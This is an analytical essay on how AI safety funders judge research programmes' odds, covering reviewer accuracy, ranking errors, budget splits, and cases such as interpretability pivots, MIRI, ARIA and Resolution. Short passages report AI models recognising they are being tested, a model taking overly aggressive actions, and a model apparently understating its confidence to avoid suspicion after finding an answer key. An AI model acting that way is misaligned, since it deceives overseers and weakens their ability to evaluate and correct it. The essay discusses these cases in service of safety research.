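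In about a third of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both found the text confusing. More time for reviewing would help with those. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading won't settle these, so a funder has to decide whose expectations to trust, or pay for an experiment that would test them.

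AI models seem to do better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments on a fixed problem. A funder choosing between interpretability and agent foundations has the harder task of deciding which problem is worth solving.

Models may also approve too many weak proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether they can spot unsound ideas in 1,099 proposals rebuilt from submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On a subset that experts had judged, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught only 5% of the weak proposals when given an ordinary prompt. A harsher prompt raised this to 56%, but the model also rejected 26% of the sound proposals. If a fifth of all proposals were sound, about 30% of those that passed screening with the harsher prompt would be sound, but about a quarter of the sound proposals would be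 lost. That might be worthwhile for a funder with too few reviewers, but it would be a poor basis for a final decision.

### What science funders' records can show

Science agencies can compare reviewers' scores with what researchers later produced. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) made this comparison for more than 130,000 standard project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. The relationship persisted after Li and Agha controlled for applicants' publication records, grant histories and institutions, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves.

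These differences are real but modest, and they are averages over thousands of grants. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that, among grants scoring in the top fifth, the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. An agency that can fund only one proposal in ten has to choose among proposals in that range.

Both analyses cover only funded projects, which makes reviewers look worse at predicting quality than they are. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with eventual quality among all applicants. If the agency funds only the top fifth, the correlation among funded projects will be about 0.26, because the lower-scoring applicants are excluded. The records also can't show whether any rejected proposals would have led to breakthroughs. To learn that, an agency would have to fund a random sample of the proposals it would normally reject and track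 their results.

AI safety funders have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a foundation rejects every long shot, its grant records will contain no successful ones, and its grantmakers may take that as proof that the rejections were right.

What reviewers reward can also change what researchers attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific goals. The institute's support raised scientists' output of papers by 39% and their output of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Its scientists also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

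That is the pattern one would expect if tolerance of failure encourages people to take risks. But the institute also offers generous funding, prestige and detailed feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of tolerating failure. Azoulay and colleagues compared the outstanding scientists it picks with others who had similar past achievements, but the institute may have seen promise that their records didn't show. The comparison is decent evidence for giving excellent researchers long grants, but much weaker evidence for extending the grant of an average team whose programme is failing.

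*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied more than 100,000 NIH grants that came up for renewal. It measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their own earlier work and how much they differed from others in their field. By every measure, the NIH renewed risky grants less often than safer ones, and the penalty was larger for newer investigators and newer fields.

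This is an association, and some of those projects may have deserved to end. But if reviewers penalise risk itself, non-renewal is weaker evidence for other funders about a theory programme's odds than about a conventional programme's.

Staff at ARPA-E, the US agency for speculative energy research, can change a project while it is running. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal records to show that staff often revised milestones, budgets and timetables in response to a project's progress, and ended some projects early. An agency that can do this doesn't need such accurate odds at the start, because it can correct some of its mistakes later. But the records can't show what the ended projects would have achieved if they had continued, so they can't show how often staff stopped the wrong ones.

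All these studies measure success in ways that suit AI safety badly. Proof that a popular approach cannot work might save the field years, yet produce one paper with few citations. A widely cited technique might mainly help companies build more capable models. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey raised this worry about the survey's top-ranked area, since forecasting new abilities could also help developers create them. In that case, an estimate of a programme's benefit could be wrong about more than its size, because the programme might do net harm.

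AI safety research also has no measure of success comparable to patents, because nothing records a catastrophe that was prevented. If AI systems cause no disaster by 2040, interpretability or control methods may have prevented one, or the danger may never have existed. A funder that used publications instead to estimate the odds of success would probably favour programmes that publish often, which a theory programme with a ten-year aim is unlikely to do.

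### How large an error reverses a ranking

Poor estimates may still rank programmes correctly if the programmes differ enough. Suppose a funder estimates that the next $1 million would do R times as much good in programme A as in programme B. This ranking is wrong if the funder has overestimated A relative to B by more than a factor of R. If R is 2, overestimating A's benefit by half and underestimating B's by a third would be enough, since together these errors amount to a factor of 2.25.

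To turn this into a probability, suppose the errors are independent and about two-thirds of estimates lie within some factor of the truth. (More exactly, the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution, and the funder has no other information about the programmes.) This is the chance that B is really the better choice:

| Estimated advantage of A | Estimates usually within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 |
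|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 times | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| 20 times | 0.1% | 3% | 18% |

Estimates for two interpretability projects with similar aims can probably be accurate to within a factor of 2, so an estimated fivefold advantage would be fairly convincing. For agent foundations, where experts disagree about whether any amount of money would help, accuracy to within a factor of 10 looks optimistic. At that accuracy, an estimated twentyfold advantage over an agent foundations programme would still favour the wrong programme almost one time in five.

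An error that affects both programmes equally doesn't matter, because the ranking stays the same if an adviser doubles the odds of everything. This is a reason to have the same people assess both programmes, which didn't happen in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. An adviser who is optimistic only about theory is a bigger problem than one who is optimistic about everything, because that bias can change the ranking.

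A funder should expect the top programme in a list of fifty to do worse than estimated, because it ranks first partly on merit and partly because somebody overestimated it. The less reliable the estimates, the further the funder should move extreme ones towards the average for similar programmes. If the estimate for a long shot is much less reliable than the one for a conventional project, this correction alone can reverse their order.

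FutureSearch's figures put AI Safety Camp's gain per dollar at about 39 times Transluce's, so by this test, errors in the probabilities are unlikely to reverse the order. But the ranking also depends on treating the two outcomes as equally valuable. If two leading companies or safety institutes documenting Transluce's tools would do more than 39 times as much good as outside groups adopting two of the camp's projects, Transluce is the better choice. A funder could well believe that, so it should spend its time estimating the value of the outcomes rather than refining the probabilities.

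Errors that reverse a close ranking often do little harm. In the earlier example of three risks with survival probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, the best split of the budget was 75/25/0. If the whole budget would really raise the 20% probability by only 10 points instead of 20, the best split becomes 25/75/0, which reverses the order of the first two risks. But a funder who kept to 75/25/0 would still raise the chance of surviving all three risks from 8% to 12.8%, compared with 13.5% for the best split. Giving nothing to the third risk is a safer decision. With constant returns, funding it would be worthwhile only if the whole budget would raise its survival probability by at least 46 points, and that probability is already within 20 points of 100%.

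### When to spread the money

Doubt about the odds doesn't by itself justify spreading a budget. If each dollar given to a programme does as much good as the last, and the programmes' benefits add together, the funder should give everything to the programme with the higher expected return, even if the funder is only 55% sure of having picked the right one. Splitting the money would make the result more predictable but lower on average.

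When returns diminish, doubt about which programme has the better odds matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a funder splits $20 million between two programmes with aims of equal value. With unlimited money, one would have a 60% chance of success and the other 5%. If the funder knows which is which, the best split is $16.2 million for the stronger programme and $3.8 million for the weaker one. If it is only 75% sure that programme A is the stronger one, its estimate of A's chance with unlimited money falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 5% = 46.25%, and its estimate of B's rises to 18.75%.

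| Division of $20 million | Expected successes if the funder is 75% sure that A is better |
|---|---|
| All to A | 0.454 |
| $16.2 million to A, $3.8 million to B | 0.544 |
| $10 million each | 0.562 |
| $12.3 million to A, $7.7 million to B | 0.570 |

An even split was clearly worse than the best division when the funder knew the odds. Here, where the odds are uncertain, it is almost as good as the best division and better than the one that would be right for a funder with no doubts. People in the laboratory lost a fifth of the possible gain by spreading money too evenly, but doing so may be much less harmful when the funder is unsure of the odds.

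Spreading the money also makes sense when small grants would reveal which programme is better, or when one success is enough and the programmes are unlikely to fail together. It makes less sense when each programme needs a minimum sum to start.

When advisers disagree about the odds, a funder can work out the best split of its money separately for each adviser's estimates. If every split gives a programme some money, the funder can grant the smallest of those amounts without waiting for the advisers to agree, and save its reviewers' time for the rest.

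## AI safety programmes that were cut, kept or started against the odds

AI safety organisations sometimes explain publicly why they stopped a line of research or started one that would probably fail. These explanations are a selected sample, because an organisation that is recruiting for a new direction has a reason to explain the change, while one that lets a grant lapse has little reason to write about it. Most of the explanations describe the odds in words instead of numbers, and nobody knows what the same money and people would otherwise have achieved.

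### A method that lost to simpler ones

Interpretability has the best-documented series of decisions to cut, keep or start research. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a neural network by finding the parts that carry out each computation and working out how they fit together. If that worked, engineers could look directly for the parts that produce deception instead of guessing from a model's behaviour.

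The main obstacle seemed to be that single neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In 2023 researchers had early success separating the concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the original network's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can reconstruct that activity. Ideally each number, or "feature", stands for one concept.

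Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that tens of millions of dollars then went into mechanistic interpretability, but that methods that had worked on tiny models failed on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

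In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, which uses only one direction in the network's activity, did better than detectors built on sparse autoencoders. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In December the team announced a broader change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, tests on present models that stand in for the real problem. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also called on more researchers "on the margin" to do the same, meaning that the next researcher should take this approach but some people could continue the older work.

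Nanda's first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test proves little if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic later used a linear probe to look for the same awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and found it 8–17% of the time, according to Astral Codex Ten. When researchers suppressed this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. They learned this without fully understanding how the model works, but they couldn't tell how much of the awareness they had removed.

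Anthropic also kept using sparse autoencoders. In one investigation of Mythos's overly aggressive actions, the autoencoders revealed features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to detect actions it shouldn't take. The method therefore still had uses after DeepMind moved away from it, though intervening on a feature that researchers only partly understand can backfire.

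DeepMind gave no odds for any of this, but it compared a method that takes many resources with one that takes few on the same task, which is close to measuring a marginal return. The comparison is good evidence that more work on sparse autoencoders would add little to detecting harmful prompts, but much weaker evidence that nobody will ever understand how a network works.

### The claim that single neurons make sense

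On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. For example, a famous neuron in an early image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects V-shaped outlines, which both have.

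On this account, many other apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's first meaning branches into related ones. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives the example of a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The claim is based on these figures. A "pole" is either the positive or the negative direction in which a neuron's activity can move.

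| Network | Year | What Cammarata counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons that he could interpret | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of a random 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90%, plus 7% with two related jobs |

The GPT-2 XL figures come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With a sample of 500, the margin of error on the 70% is only about four points either way. The larger problem is that the rows count different things, and a looser definition of "one main meaning" would raise the later figures even if researchers understood no more than before. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

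Nanda made a similar objection, saying that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with others. Even a small unexplained share matters, because if researchers understand 97% of neurons and a behaviour depends on 50 drawn at random, they have only a 22% chance of understanding all 50.

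Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. In January 2026, nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computations as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) then ran a stricter test at Goodfire, reported in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of ten million prompts, they found the neurons that most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's next word, then grouped the neurons that kept appearing together. On new prompts, they checked whether deleting a group changed the prediction, and whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group and deleted nearly everything else in the same layers. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that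 starts with a vowel. Those six, plus four that matter across a wide range of prompts, can mostly stand in for all 86,016 neurons in their layers.

Groups of at most 128 neurons could account for the work of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, and for the work of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Common phrases made up the largest share of the explained prompts, at 31%, while looking up information and doing calculations made up 3%. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each prompt and say that their method will have missed some groups, so the true share could be higher than 10.3%. Still, explaining how a model completes stock phrases is much easier than finding a plan to deceive someone, and knowing what a neuron responds to is much easier than showing that a small group of neurons does a whole job.

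### Cutting early or keeping the option

Seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the other direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey says the team will focus on safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months and put less into explaining networks completely, which has proved difficult. Work on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already builds monitors on these tools, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

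Such a tool is itself an AI model. Researchers give it another model's internal activity and reward it for correct statements about what that model is processing. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which Mythos came across an answer key by accident, and the tool's output suggested that Mythos was understating its confidence to avoid looking suspicious. Nobody knows how the interpreting model reaches its conclusions, and it tends to guess when it is unsure. The team is accepting a useful reading without an explanation, and DeepMind made roughly the same trade-off a year earlier.

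Cammarata's history seems to support patience. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he once left interpretability "pessimistic" about its progress. A funder who treated that pessimism as final might have given up on the whole aim, which would have been a serious mistake if the new claim holds up.

In March 2025, DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. That decision looks right whether or not Cammarata is correct that ordinary neurons already make sense. If they do, researchers have less need of a second network to untangle them. But the later decision to stop aiming at full reverse-engineering might turn out badly.

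It is also unclear whether anyone needed to pay to keep that option open. Cammarata left and came back, and Goodfire, whose commercial backers valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, supported the new work. A foundation gains little by funding an option that somebody else will keep open. Cammarata also returned to the same network, GPT-2 XL, with much better AI tools than he had in 2023. To the extent that the tools explain the improvement, three more years of the 2023 approach would have achieved little, and stopping and restarting cost less than continuing would have.

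Lindsey's 18-month time frame adds a separate reason to cut. Suppose a funder and a research team both believe Cammarata, and the new evidence trebles the chance of a nearly complete understanding of large models, from 5% to 15% within ten years and from 0.5% to 1.5% within 18 months. For a funder who can wait ten years, the chance of success has risen by ten percentage points. For a team that expects to need the answer in 18 months, the gain is only one point, so it may reasonably carry on as before.

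This sequence is decent evidence for dropping a method early once a cheap rival beats it on the same task, but poor evidence for abandoning the aim behind it. Before abandoning an aim, a funder would want to know whether anyone else is still pursuing it, and whether a few people would be enough to notice when better tools had changed the odds of success.

### MIRI runs out of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent most of two decades on the theory of how to build an advanced AI system that would reliably pursue the goals its designers intended, specialising in agent foundations. At the end of 2020 it announced that a set of research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort.

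In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It made policy and public communication its priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

MIRI cut back its theoretical research because it expected the theory to arrive too late, though it never argued that the theory was impossible. It hoped that a halt would give researchers more time. The research and the policy campaign are therefore complements, since the theory is worth much more if the campaign succeeds. But if governments did agree to a halt, demand for theorists would rise sharply just after the best-known team had dispersed.

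How much that matters depends on what work other organisations continued. Understanding Trust, the agent theory project in FutureSearch's forecasts, was asking for only $144,000. For that amount, a funder can keep a few people working on the problem without believing that they will finish in time. It is harder to tell whether they could train others quickly enough after a halt, and MIRI's experience provides no evidence on this.

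### ARIA stops paying for what was coming anyway

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a formal specification.

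One part of the plan would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that this required. ARIA stopped the competition to choose that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David "davidad" Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that they would more likely than not select no team. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the needed abilities would soon "come online" without ARIA's help. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, which Dalrymple writes hadn't occurred to him.

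The abilities had become more likely to arrive in time. Suppose that in 2024 they had a 30% chance of doing so without ARIA's money and 50% with it, and that by late 2025 those figures were 85% and 90%. The programme's odds of success would have risen from 50% to 90%, but the grant would have added only 5 percentage points instead of 20. A funder who ranked programmes by their odds of success would have favoured this one more, even though the case for funding it had weakened.

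ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to another part of the programme, which builds open-source tools for writing and checking formal proofs. It could do this because it had not yet committed the money. Applicants had already spent time preparing bids for the competition, which ended before anyone judged them.

ARIA then made a further cut to the part of the programme meant to try the methods in physical systems such as energy grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped the planned second round of funding, let existing projects run to their scheduled end, and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. It explained that the original plan had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption had proved wrong.

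Nora Ammann took over as programme director when Dalrymple became an adviser. Her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), confirms the change of aim. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since backed eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

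ARIA dropped one component because it would probably happen anyway, and moved away from the larger goal because it was unlikely to be achieved. Both reasons are sound, but they have different implications for judging the programme later. The programme, which is due to end in 2027, may well produce secure software. That would be an achievement, but a funder would learn very little from it about whether the 2024 plan for controlling powerful AI was worth the money.

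### A large grant for bets that may all fail

The nonprofit Resolution had existed for about a month when it received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger calling the grant the funder's biggest yet for technical safety.

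The aim is to have principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that its good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations that are hard to test. One such reason would be a proof that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training. Resolution hopes to prove this under stated assumptions about training, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't expect to prove it for neural networks themselves.

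In its launch statement, Resolution says that all of its research bets could fail and that it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. The argument for funding it therefore depends on it having several. It lists five areas of interest, and if each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 41%. But the plan relies heavily on AI to speed up the research. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this works in time, that each area then has an independent one-in-three chance of success, and that all five fail otherwise. Each area still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 26%.

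(Resolution would object that this treats its areas as separate attempts. It expects partial results in one area to fill gaps in another, which is its main reason for putting them in one organisation. Learning theory might show when in training to intervene, for example, and debate might show what to change.)

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Those conditions protect the funder from giving money that Resolution can't use, but they don't test whether any of the theory works, as research milestones in a staged grant would. Leaving out such milestones may be sensible for theory, but the full $160 million could be paid out before anyone has learned much about the odds of success.

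The process took six weeks from the first conversation, which suits a funder short of reviewers, but the grant may put more strain on the supply of researchers. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and admits that recruiting experienced researchers may add to the shortage of people who could found other organisations.

Failure could still be useful, since Resolution also wants to find and publicise obstacles that show alignment is hard. It gives this as one reason for staying outside the AI companies. Five years without a result would be much less useful than a clear obstacle, because failing to prove a method safe is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

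AI companies can see the case for such bets too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced about £5.6 million, a small sum for a company of its size, for the Alignment Project. Resolution's founders from the AI Security Institute had helped to run this fund of over £27 million. OpenAI reasoned that if the dominant methods did not scale as expected, "uncorrelated" outside work would become especially important.

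### Whether automated research changes the odds

The best direct evidence on automated safety research is encouraging but limited. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they tackled in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

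The title's "well-characterized" matters because agents can try many fixes and keep whatever works when people have already defined a failure and can score it. This should raise the odds of pragmatic interpretability, which uses proxy tasks, more than those of research whose main difficulty is deciding what to measure. A fix that works on a small model may still fail on a much stronger one or teach it to hide the failure.

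Resolution is betting that theory can also benefit from AI. Its founders pointed out that AI had settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points. But they wrote that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. The point about judgement fits what Baig and colleagues found when they asked models to choose between safety proposals. Resolution plans to have experienced people direct many AI agents, and to check the results with both proofs and experiments.

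Two checks can help a lot if they catch different mistakes. Suppose one in a hundred machine-generated ideas is sound, and each check passes 90% of sound ideas and 20% of unsound ones. After one check, 4% of the surviving ideas are sound. After two independent checks, 17% are. If both checks miss the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. A bad definition of "safe" could cause this, because a proof and an experiment that both rely on it would both succeed. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

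ARIA and Resolution drew opposite conclusions from the same rapid progress in AI, and both could be right. ARIA was about to pay for abilities that AI companies had strong reasons to develop themselves. Resolution wants to use those abilities on questions that it thinks the companies neglect. Better AI makes grants that would duplicate it less valuable and grants that would apply it to other problems more valuable.

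### Four objections to where the effort goes

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field has drifted towards easy problems. His *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice studies how to make a model reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the evidence people would use to check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, produces modest results, feels encouraged and keeps his funding. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on problems where progress is easy to show, whether or not it matters.

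If Wentworth is right, the shifts at DeepMind and Anthropic are weaker evidence against the ambitious work than they look. Teams under this kind of pressure would move towards measurable work even if the ambitious work were more valuable, so the two shifts aren't independent evidence.

Wentworth's account doesn't show that funders should have kept paying Alice, though, because she had no way forward and more money would not have given her one. He accepts this and wants the field to recruit people at roughly the level of a physicist with a doctorate, who can make progress on the hard problems. He also concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The grant to Resolution doesn't fit neatly into his account either. It was Coefficient Giving's largest technical safety grant and went to an organisation built around theory, but one of Resolution's main interests is debate,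 which is Bob's topic.

Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wants the field to reward ambitious projects that fail. This would counter the fear of a wasted career that Cotton-Barratt described. But good and bad projects can both end without results, so a funder that rewarded every ambitious failure would attract many ambitious proposals, including bad ones. It is probably best to reward what other people can learn from the failure. DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders would easily qualify, since they gave other teams a reason to try the cheap method first.

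Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objects to interpretability research because able people who spend years trying to understand networks could be working on safeguards that would help sooner. Redwood once did interpretability research itself and now works mainly on AI control, so Shlegeris has acted on this view and also has a stake in it. His objection applies even if interpretability is useful, as long as the alternative is more useful.

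The best reply to this objection is that not all of the people and money could be moved from one field to the other. Some researchers came to safety because they wanted to know how networks work, and Goodfire's investors would probably not put the same money into AI control. The objection applies most strongly to a foundation choosing between two grants, or to an engineer who would be equally happy in either field. It is also somewhat weaker since 2025, because DeepMind and Anthropic now favour pragmatic work that is much closer to what Shlegeris wants people to do.

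Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, opposes alignment research because he considers it harmful rather than hopeless. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to whoever controls them, and it may help companies justify building stronger ones. Anyone who accepts this has to reverse the usual reasoning about odds, because a harmful programme is worse the more likely it is to succeed.

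Casper's objection matters even to a funder who isn't sure it is right. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a successful programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a 30% chance that it would raise the risk by four because companies would respond by moving faster. The expected benefit of success is then only 0.2 points, a seventh of the 1.4 points expected if the programme had no effect in the second case.

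The best reply is that companies are building these systems anyway, and that a system nobody controls would be worse than one controlled by the wrong people. This reply is persuasive where alignment research has little effect on the pace of development, but less so where a company is waiting for a safety method before it releases a product. The objection is also much stronger against training methods that make a product more obedient than against research that might expose a danger, such as interpretability tools that detect when a model is cheating or a proof that a popular safeguard can't work.
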